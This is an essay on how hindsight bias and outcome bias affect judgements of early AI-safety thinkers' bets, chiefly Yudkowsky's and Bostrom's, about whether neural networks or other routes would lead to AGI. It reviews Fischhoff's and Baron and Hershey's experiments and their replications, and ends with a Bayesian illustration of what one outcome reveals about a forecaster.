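# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging early AI-safety bets about the route to AGI

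## What did early AI-safety thinkers say about the route to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means a machine that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Around 2000, nobody knew how to build one, and researchers disagreed about where to start. Some wrote down facts and rules of inference by hand. Others trained networks of simple units on examples, or hoped to copy the brain directly. Each of these broad approaches is a possible route to AGI. The few people who already worried that AGI might be dangerous had to guess which route would lead to AGI first, because a safety method designed for one kind of machine may be useless on another.

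Most early AI-safety thinkers expected little soon from neural networks. From 2012 on, deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and computation) overtook its rivals in one field after another. Critics now cite that result as evidence that the early thinkers reasoned badly. The critics may be right, but whether a forecast came true doesn't settle whether it was well reasoned, and psychologists have documented two biases that make the reasoning hard to judge afterwards. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to grade a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the decider could have known. Separating bad reasoning from bad luck first requires an accurate record of what these people wrote, and that record is messier than either their critics or their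 defenders tend to allow.

### The group and the candidate routes

The early AI-safety thinkers were a tiny group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The phrase goes back to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and that repeated improvements would quickly take them far beyond human intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. He also co-edited the book that included Yudkowsky's best-known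 early chapter on AI risk, but the two men pictured AGI arriving in different ways.

Most of the routes can be ranked by how closely they copy the brain. Symbolic AI ("good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI) copies it least. Programmers write explicit symbols and rules of inference, as the Cyc project had done since the 1980s to try to encode common sense. Connectionism, whose current form is deep learning, borrows one idea from biology, a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of its connections. Whole brain emulation, or "uploading", copies the brain most closely. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and run the resulting map as a program.

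Several other routes don't fit neatly on a line between symbolic AI and neural networks. Genetic algorithms produce programs by variation and selection. Bayesian networks calculate with probabilities over a graph of connected variables. A designed architecture would combine many specialised parts, each engineered for its own job. So a person who doubted neural networks in 2005 was not necessarily betting on symbolic AI, although people often retell the story as if those were the only two options.

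The texts that critics now quote date from 1998 to 2008, before deep learning's success. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A team at Google published the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

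### Bostrom's brain-inspired route

Bostrom had the more favourable view of machines that learn. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he made a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, within the first third of the twenty-first century. He began with hardware, estimating that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and about 5 bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a figure of 10¹⁴ by comparing the retina with the computation that a robot needs for the same edge detection and then scaling up to the whole brain. If computing power doubled every twelve to eighteen months, the best supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

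Hardware is useless without software, so Bostrom considered software next. He dismissed Cyc because a system that people had to supply with facts by hand would hardly convince anyone that superintelligence was coming. He wanted methods that needed less human input, above all machines that learn as a child does. But he was unenthusiastic about backpropagation, the main learning method of the day and still the standard way to train a neural network. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. Bostrom wrote that this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time tended to rise dramatically with size. It also required someone to provide the right answer for every output, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come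 from outside a few specialised tasks.

He looked instead to the brain's learning rules. One candidate was Hebbian learning, which needs no teacher. He thought it would have to be combined with at least reward-driven learning, and maybe with undiscovered rules too. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three rules.

The plan would fail if every human ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, because engineers would have to copy too much detail. Bostrom thought the evidence suggested that the cortex instead starts out as a fairly general-purpose learner. When experimenters rerouted visual input into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex is a general-purpose learner, neuroscientists need to discover only its basic principles, and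 Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that this would take fifteen years, until 2012.

He was only partly right. Although 2012 was the year of the ImageNet result, he was dating a discovery in neuroscience, and neuroscientists still have not settled how the brain learns. He backed the family of methods that succeeded, but the ImageNet winners used backpropagation, the algorithm he had doubted, in a network of several hundred thousand units. The lack of a teacher also turned out to be a smaller obstacle than he thought, because the text itself supplies the right answer when a language model learns to predict the next word. How much credit he deserves depends on how finely one distinguishes the routes to AGI, and people rarely agree on that before they start judging predictions.

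Bostrom kept to the general idea in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, where he again proposed to find out how the brain works and "copy nature's solution". His postscripts to the 1998 paper are more useful because they are dated. On 30 October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, had overtaken Moravec's estimate for the brain without any apparent dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had never denied that there was a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033, which is still in the future, below 50%.

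### Yudkowsky against both camps

On 14 September 1998, aged nineteen, Yudkowsky called both symbolic AI and connectionism "flat wrong" in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He was replying to a mailing-list correspondent who predicted that memory, analogy and imagination would emerge from artificial neural networks. By connectionism he meant the doctrine that nobody can program intelligence explicitly, so one has to catch it in a neural net. He believed that programmers would have to write thought by hand, with a great deal of hard work, and that it would not materialise from abstract symbol manipulation or inside a network.

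Four years later, Yudkowsky (2002) set out the theory behind this in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He argued that intelligence is a "supersystem" of many specialised parts that depend on one another, as organs do. He drew on evolutionary psychology, which treats the mind as a collection of adaptations that natural selection accumulated one at a time. His own design had five layers: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He blamed AI's fifty years of disappointing results on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He argued that this hope led each project to focus on a single feature of the mind, such as logic, parallelism or randomness, and leave out the rest.

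Early AI-safety thinkers were most critical of symbolic AI. Yudkowsky thought semantic nets, diagrams in which labelled links join words to other words, were poisonous to the field. He pointed out that if someone replaced every word in such a net with a random name, nobody could work out which name had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". To show why he found the approach absurd, he imagined researchers who did not understand addition trying to build an adding machine by entering each sum as a separate fact. He wrote that hopeful futurists in that world would blame slow computers for the failure of Artificial Addition.

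He criticized neural networks less harshly. He said the early enthusiasts who boasted of "the same parallel architecture as the human brain" should have claimed an earthworm's at most, and that even this would have been wrong because real neurons are so complicated. He granted that a network could learn any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", meaning a problem where small improvements lead step by step towards a solution. But he thought this made it only a generic tool, and "genericity is not the same as generality". In retrospect, what he granted matters more than this distinction, because if the limit depends on available computing power, it moves every year, and he did not work out how far it might go.

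Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions from the brain. Bostrom noted that the cortex is flexible enough for one region to take over another's work, and concluded that a few learning rules might be enough. Yudkowsky thought a learning rule by itself would leave out nearly everything, because each hemisphere has 52 anatomically distinct areas. Since 2012, engineers have come to use much the same training methods for text, images and board games, which favours Bostrom on this point, at least for machines, but is weaker evidence about brains.

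Rejecting both camps was not eccentric at the time. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had also sided with neither extreme in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, where he complained that people expect intelligence to have a simple, compact explanation.

The passages that critics quote most often come from Yudkowsky's blog. In *Cached Thoughts* (2007) he described how people repeat stored answers instead of thinking a question through, and in *The "Outside the Box" Box* (2007) he made neural networks his main example. He wrote that outsiders who are asked for a revolutionary idea in AI answer "neural networks", an idea that had been around for three decades without producing general intelligence. He returned to the subject in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, dates that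 post to 17 November 2008 and summarises its view as being that logical and connectionist AI are just two designs out of many.

In the 2008 post, he criticized one bad argument, that symbolic AI has failed and therefore its opposite will succeed. He replied that ten thousand failures do not show what will work. He praised backpropagation as simple mathematics that performs well on a wide class of problems, and he wrote excitedly about a robot that had learned to run in about a minute using a network of about twenty neurons. He also said that symbolic systems would never yield general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. He made no comparable claim about neural networks in the post, but he did remark that they too had been "failing" for thirty years, adding that he drew no conclusion from this fact alone. In the comments, he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons".

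Those posts hardly mention danger, but it is the whole subject of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote there that neural networks are opaque, because users have no idea how a network makes its decisions and nobody can easily change that. He added that the people who refined the technique over decades had not been thinking about "Friendly AI", his term for AI that keeps benevolent goals stable while it improves itself. His nightmare was a world with many mature, powerful methods that people could combine into an unfriendly AI but could not use to build a friendly one.

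Yudkowsky had foreseen something close to this two years earlier. In the August 2006 draft of the chapter, he compared the early hopes for backpropagation to alchemy, calling them wishful thinking with no account of why the recipe should produce gold (Yudkowsky, 2006). Later in the draft, though, he described one path to catastrophe in which AI arises through an "accretion of working algorithms" without researchers deeply understanding how the combined system works. He kept the remark about wishful thinking in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, and the philosopher Colin Allen picked it out in his published reply.

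### Three claims that people run together

Later readers have found at least three different claims in these texts: that neural networks will not work, that they will not work soon, and that nobody can make them safe. A person can hold any of these without the others. For example, someone may be alarmed that neural networks are opaque because they expect them to succeed quickly.

Yudkowsky's writings of 1998 and 2002 give the clearest support for the claim that neural networks will not work, but even there he meant that no single generic method would produce a general mind by itself. He allowed that such methods might support the early stages of a larger system. The claim that neural networks will not work soon is harder to find. The passages that people quote sound impatient, but he attached no date to neural networks in them. He stated the claim about safety most carefully, and more mildly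 than his readers tend to remember. In the 2008 chapter he wrote that one cannot "easily" make a network transparent, and he reserved the phrase "intrinsically unsuited" for evolutionary programming.

More than a decade later, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and a commenter who writes as Vaniver argued about which of these claims the posts of 2007 and 2008 had made. Turner said Yudkowsky was wrong because he had made fun of people who were excited about neural networks, which then did extremely well. Vaniver thought this was too simple. He read Yudkowsky as mocking people who repeat a slogan, and argued that "neural networks" as the slogan used the term were not what produced AlphaGo. He said most of the difficulty in building AlphaGo was finding the right architecture and buying computers fast enough to train it. Vaniver conceded that if the received wisdom had been "we need faster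 computers", it would have looked pretty good.

Vaniver cited the twenty-neuron robot as proof that Yudkowsky had no prejudice against neural networks as such. Turner thought the same robot supported his own side, because each neuron had a name and its own equation, and the builders knew exactly how it worked. The example therefore fitted Yudkowsky's belief that AGI would have to come from a design that people understand. Turner then collected Yudkowsky's dismissive remarks from several posts and asked whether someone who anticipated the deep learning revolution could plausibly have written them.

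Vaniver suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of modern networks, he would probably have kept quiet about it, to avoid advertising a powerful technique that nobody could make safe. Turner answered that a person with a dangerous prediction can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the prediction but can later prove what he wrote. Without such a record, a secret forecast deserves no credit even if it was correct. The idea that Yudkowsky secretly foresaw the success of neural networks also fits the evidence poorly, because he publicly belittled them, and someone who wanted to hide their promise could more easily have said nothing about them.

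Vaniver and Turner ended closer to agreement than they began. Vaniver accepted that the posts count against Yudkowsky's research taste about what will work, though not necessarily about what people can make safe. Turner accepted that the networks of 2007 lacked things that the later breakthroughs needed, but he found this uninteresting because nobody expects AGI from experiments that have already failed. He thought it mattered more whether a research direction had a future.

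Turner seems to have the stronger case about what the posts meant. Yudkowsky's logical point, that one method's failure is no evidence for its rival, is correct regardless of what happened next. But if he had expected much from neural networks, he would not have repeatedly used them as his standard example of a stale idea. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders go further than Vaniver and say that his main objection was always opacity and that he was wrong only about timing. The 2008 chapter fits that account well, but the 2002 paper does not, because it gives reasons unrelated to safety or timing for thinking that a generic learner lacks most of what a mind needs.

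Fifteen years later, he still objected to the opacity but had mostly dropped his doubt about capability. In a 2023 TED talk, he called modern AI systems giant, inscrutable matrices of numbers, and guessed that something smarter than humanity would come after "zero to two" more breakthroughs the size of the transformer.

### How far the question is settled in late 2026

The route to AGI stayed unsettled for longer than people now remember. In 2014, two years after the ImageNet result, The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* still listed several paths and left open which would arrive first.

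Few people now dispute that deep learning produces the most capable AI systems, though whether any of them amounts to AGI is still contested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored very high on a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, but the foundation (September 2026) said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was not claiming the model is AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the label, as Expansión (September 2026) reported in *AGI has arrived*. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, still holds that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy (September 2026) in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

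Not all of these doubts, if correct, would support the early sceptics. LeCun's preferred alternative is also a neural network that learns to predict how the world behaves, so if it succeeded, the winning route would still be connectionist, though a different branch of connectionism. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbolic machinery alongside them. If the first undisputed AGI were such a hybrid, Yudkowsky's old complaint that no generic learner is enough on its own would look much better than it does today.

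## What are hindsight bias and outcome bias, and how large are they?

Anyone who reads the posts of 1998 to 2008 today knows how well deep learning has done since. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how such knowledge distorts judgement. Hindsight bias changes how likely people think an event was beforehand. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of that research, describes a voter who in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the election and decides, once he has won, that his chances in August were at least 80%. Outcome bias changes how people rate a decision, even when they know exactly what odds the decision-maker faced.

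A person can show either bias without the other. Suppose a patient with severe heart pain chooses a bypass operation that should relieve the pain and add five years to his life, although 8% of patients die from it. He dies. One observer says the risk was obviously more like 20%, but that he was right to take even that risk. She shows hindsight bias because she raised the odds after learning that he died, but she doesn't show outcome bias because she doesn't judge his choice more harshly. Another observer accepts that the risk was 8% but calls the operation a bad decision, though he would have praised it if the patient had lived. He shows outcome bias without hindsight bias.

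Critics of the early AI-safety thinkers may overestimate how promising neural networks looked in 2005, which is hindsight bias. Or they may estimate that correctly but still mark people down because their guess turned out wrong, which is outcome bias.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias for his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), he gave students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account and estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence saying that one of these outcomes had really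 happened. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

Students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons across the four cases, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. False endings had this effect as well as true ones. This is a reason to doubt the impression that neural networks were obviously going to win, since a victory for symbolic AI would probably look obvious now too.

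The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One line of the account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.78 out of 7, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Someone who knows the 2012 ImageNet result will likewise tend to find the early successes of neural networks more important than a reader in 2005 would have.

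A higher estimate isn't always a mistake, because an outcome can be fair evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff therefore asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. A second group had to guess the answers of students at other universities who had not been told the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A critic who asks what Yudkowsky ought to have seen in 2005 faces much the same task as the second group.

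### Remembering one's own forecasts

People are little better at recalling their own past opinions. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested this in *I Knew It Would Happen*, using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, without warning, they had to recall those probabilities, or reconstruct them if they had forgotten. They then said which events they thought had happened.

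About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hard to tell from chance. The first error affected 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

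Forgetting alone would pull answers towards the middle of the scale, so the best measure of the bias is the gap between answers for events students thought had happened and answers for events they thought had not. On the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students who had said 50% remembered saying a little over 70% if they thought the event had happened, and just under 40% if they thought it had not. If memory shifts this much in six months, anyone's unaided memory of what they thought about neural networks in 2005 is weak evidence.

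Experts also show hindsight bias. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts over about two decades and found that they remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Roese and Vohs quote his conclusion that people may need humility about their past predictions before they can be realistic about what they can predict now. Roese and Vohs also report two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found in 1991 that experts showed less hindsight bias, but in 2004 Guilbault and colleagues, with more studies and a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and the bias. So an engineer who understands neural networks very well may be no better than anyone else at recalling how promising they seemed twenty years ago.

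### Good decisions with bad results

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people mark down a decision for its result even when hindsight bias cannot be the reason, so they stated the odds in every case. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind a series of medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). Some of the cases were identical except for the result. A physician's decision to perform a bypass operation received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision led to success.

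Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no, although they had all done so. Four students said they had ignored the result, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Ratings of a decision also depended on how the rejected option would have turned out. In an experiment on gambles, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he would learn the gamble's result whichever he chose. Raters were told he took the $200. They rated this choice 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. Early AI-safety thinkers who passed over neural networks are in a similar position to the man who took the $200 and then learned that the gamble would have won.

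Another of the experiments suggests that outcomes affect whom people trust afterwards. Students in Baron's class imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that each of them would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer reds, but less sense after a red one. So the classmate who lost both draws had decided better than the one who won both. But of the 29 students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let her choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that she had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

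This matters for the history of AI because people use old forecasts to decide whose next forecast to believe. If they behave like the students Baron studied, they will trust a lucky forecaster too much, even when they have enough information to see that the forecaster's reasoning was poor.

### How well the findings have held up

Twenty undergraduates are too few to measure an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass scenario with 692 people online. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected data. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the success with the failure. The average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure.

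Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Aiyer and colleagues found a d of 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Both effects are large or nearly so, but they come from a single scenario, which may produce unusually large effects.

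Only 44 people in the replication said that the result should not count. They also showed the bias (d = 0.64), but with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Nearly everyone else was neutral or thought that the result should count, unlike the students Baron and Hershey had asked. This suggests that many people judge decisions by results on principle. Telling them that they are doing it won't help much, because they see nothing wrong with it.

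The evidence on hindsight bias is more mixed. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's experiment in which people answer as if they did not know the outcome, and found an effect of d = 0.60 with 890 participants. They also repeated a later experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge scientific results, and found d = 0.40 with 608 participants, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's public register of replications. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the register's entry on Fischhoff's own paper, also lists two failed replications. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the experiment has low replicability.

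Two of the three attempts to replicate hindsight bias failed. That is a reason for caution, particularly because Gilad Feldman of the University of Hong Kong co-authored both the one success and the successful replication of outcome bias. The failures are a weaker reason to doubt that hindsight bias exists, since Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on it, in settings from medical diagnosis to labour disputes. The bias is probably real and of medium size, but its size in any particular case is hard to know.

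Fischhoff calculated that learning an outcome approximately doubled its odds, which gives a rough idea of how hindsight bias could affect a judgement about AI. Suppose a careful person in 2005 would have given neural networks a 20% chance, or odds of one to four. Doubling the odds to one to two would make the same evidence seem to support a 33% chance. That is enough to make a reasonable doubter look careless, but not to make a 5% chance look like a near-certainty, so hindsight bias can't explain away every complaint about the early forecasts.

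But the laboratory figure may well be too low for this case. Fischhoff's students learned the outcome from one sentence, while today's critics have watched deep learning succeed for fourteen years and heard many explanations of why. According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story people can tell about an outcome, the stronger their hindsight bias.

### "Anyone could see neural networks would win"

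Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), a sense of inevitability ("it had to happen") and a sense of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). The sentence "anyone could see neural networks would win" can express any of the three, and each needs a different kind of check.

If the speaker means he saw it himself, he is relying on memory. He may sincerely remember being enthusiastic about neural networks in 2005, even if he saw them at the time as one interesting option among several. Only something he wrote then can settle this.

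He may mean instead that neural networks were bound to win, given cheaper computers and the growth of the internet. This is a claim about causes, and tidy stories make it feel truer than it is. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead see that many causes may lead to many results, but when they look back they trace one result to one or a few causes and forget about chance. Simply imagining another result tends to weaken the bias, but a thought such as "if only Yudkowsky had taken backpropagation seriously, he would have seen it" can strengthen it, because it offers a satisfying explanation of what happened.

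Taken literally, though, the sentence means that people in 2005 had enough evidence to know that neural networks would win. This does not follow even if their win was inevitable. A solar eclipse is inevitable, but someone who knows no astronomy cannot foresee it. Testing the claim requires looking at the evidence a person could reasonably have had at the end of 2005. The claim might pass that test even if the person making it is biased.

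Being right also makes people think better of their own judgement. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells, who showed people a video about a couple, told them that one partner had had an affair, and asked them to guess which. Those who learned they had guessed correctly were more likely to say they had paid close attention and that the evidence had supported their guess. They also later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. Forecasters who backed neural networks early may overrate their methods in the same way.

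### What reduces the bias

Warning people about these biases does little to reduce them. Even when Fischhoff explicitly told people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average effect fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Baron and Hershey likewise concluded that understanding outcome bias is not enough to get rid of it.

The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how things could have gone otherwise. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, Arkes and colleagues gave physicians a patient's symptoms, several possible diagnoses and the correct one. Physicians who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. The method can backfire if people try to list too many alternatives, because they find this difficult and take the difficulty as a sign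 that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend listing two or three at most.

The 2012 breakthrough in neural networks would probably have come later if the video game market had not made fast graphics chips cheap, or if nobody had assembled a collection of labelled images as big as ImageNet. A rival method might have improved in the meantime.

Researchers have done less work on how to reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues, who found that people showed less outcome bias if they had to think about the decision-maker's intentions before they gave a rating. A critic could do something similar by setting out an early thinker's reasons in full before asking whether the forecast came true. Neither method corrects a faulty memory, which requires written records.

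### The correction of January 2026

A critic of Yudkowsky wrote in an online forum that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group, around 2015 or 2016, that he didn't think deep learning was the way to AGI and that symbolic AI was more likely to work. Another user thought this was made up and quoted the 2008 post in which Yudkowsky had ruled out symbolic systems. The critic stood by the claim and suggested that Yudkowsky might have changed his mind after 2008. In a separate comment, the critic told the same story but dated it to around 2017.

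On 18 January 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, the critic added a note to both posts. In it, the critic reported misremembering "some important details" of exchanges with Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger between about 2016 and 2018, and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. The withdrawal removes one piece of evidence that Yudkowsky was still betting on symbolic AI in those years, but it does not show that he expected much from deep learning.

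This one error can't prove hindsight bias. Fischhoff could identify a bias only because he compared whole groups and found that their errors ran in the same direction. The error here also seems to run in the direction opposite to the one hindsight bias would produce. People with hindsight bias usually overestimate how much others foresaw, so they should remember Yudkowsky as more favourable to neural networks than he was.

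A simpler explanation may be that the critic mixed up what two people said, or assumed that anyone who doubted deep learning must have favoured symbolic AI. People also make ordinary mistakes about details. Yudkowsky's blog post *Hindsight bias*, for example, attributes the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, but the experiment comes from a paper Fischhoff wrote alone. The critic's case does show how easily people in this debate can treat a confident memory as evidence, and why such memories are worth checking against the record.

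### Calling every failure bad luck

People whose forecasts failed have their own bias toward saying that nobody could have known, which clears them of blame. Roese and Vohs describe several studies in which people showed less hindsight bias after a bad result than after a good one. Other studies found the opposite. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, for example, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

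One proposed explanation is that hindsight bias depends on whether people felt in control. People responsible for a failure protect themselves by saying they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders, who aren't to blame, can flatter themselves by saying they knew it all along.

If this is right, both sides of the argument about early AI safety have a motive to misjudge what could have been foreseen in 2005. Researchers who spent years assuming that neural networks would not lead to AGI have a reason to say that deep learning's success was unforeseeable, and critics who made no forecast at the time have a reason to call it obvious. Either claim could be true, but neither side's saying so is strong evidence for it.

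An appeal to luck is sometimes correct, and rejecting every such appeal would be outcome bias. But people tend to appeal to luck selectively, taking credit for their successes and blaming circumstances for their failures. A forecaster who always does this can never learn that his method is bad. The claim that Yudkowsky was wrong only about timing can likewise keep his defenders from recognizing a bad method if they would accept any date as close enough.

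The excuse of bad luck is much easier to check if someone wrote down a probability beforehand. Someone who gave neural networks a 20% chance of success in 2005 can fairly say that the less likely outcome happened. Someone who gave no number may also have been unlucky, but that is hard to show, and he can't blame luck if he would have claimed credit had neural networks failed.

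## How much can one outcome tell us about a forecaster?

If someone gave neural networks a 20% chance of success, their success is some evidence that the person forecasts badly, though it can't by itself rule out bad luck. If the things a person rates at 20% keep happening, that person is a bad forecaster, and the first one is already part of the evidence. So a critic who ignores the result entirely also makes a mistake.

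### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes can be evidence about the quality of a decision. In their bypass experiment, people knew everything the physician knew, but outside the laboratory the decision-maker often knows things that the judge doesn't. A bad result is then some reason to suspect that the decision-maker ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey pointed out that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. They thought outcomes were most useful when a judge has little other information, and especially when decision-makers have a motive to mislead.

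A result can also correct the judge's own estimate of the odds, just as a card drawn from the unknown deck in the classroom experiment gives some evidence of how many red cards that deck holds.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticized other researchers for not showing that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it must have rained. A wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a pipe may have burst, but it can be quite good evidence of rain, depending on how often pipes burst. Likewise, a good result is evidence of a good decision only to the extent that bad decisions would have turned out worse.

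Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, distinguish evidence from bias in much the same way. They consider people biased to the degree that they give the outcome too much weight relative to whatever else they know. They asked 282 people in Britain and Germany about the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to give London the 2012 Games. People who thought the Games had gone well tended to think better of the decision, with correlations of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany. Some of this reliance on the outcome may have been sensible, because most respondents presumably had little idea what the committee knew in 2005.

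The case of the early AI-safety thinkers falls between those of the physician and the committee. Anyone can read the reasons they published, but nobody in 2005 could look up the odds that neural networks would succeed, as a surgeon can look up an operation's death rate. Deep learning's success is therefore legitimate evidence about what the odds were and who judged them well, though this doesn't establish how strong the evidence is.

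### The arithmetic of a single result

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much we can learn about a forecaster from one outcome, if we have the necessary probabilities. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that in 2005 Ruth gave neural networks a 20% chance of being the route to AGI, and Carl gave them 5%. A judge believes that one of them reasoned soundly from the evidence and got the probability about right, but has no idea which one.

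If Ruth's number was right, something with a 20% chance has happened. If Carl's was, something with a 5% chance has happened. The result is four times as probable on the first supposition, and this figure of 4 to 1 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule says:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Even odds become 4 to 1, so the judge's confidence that Ruth was the sound reasoner should rise from 50% to 80%. That leaves a 20% chance that Carl reasoned soundly and was unlucky.

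The result is weaker evidence the closer the two forecasts were. In the table, Ruth always says 20% and the judge always starts from even odds.

| Carl's forecast | Likelihood ratio in Ruth's favour | Judge's confidence in Ruth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 15% | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 18% | 1.11 to 1 | 53% |

The success of neural networks is strong evidence against someone who gave them almost no chance, but only weak evidence against someone who was slightly more doubtful than a careful person would have been. A critic who wants to use the result against Yudkowsky first needs a rough idea of the probability he would have given, and of the probability a careful person would have given.

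What the judge believed before the outcome matters just as much. If she had already read both arguments and thought Carl's was four times as likely to be the sound one, the result would only bring her to even odds.

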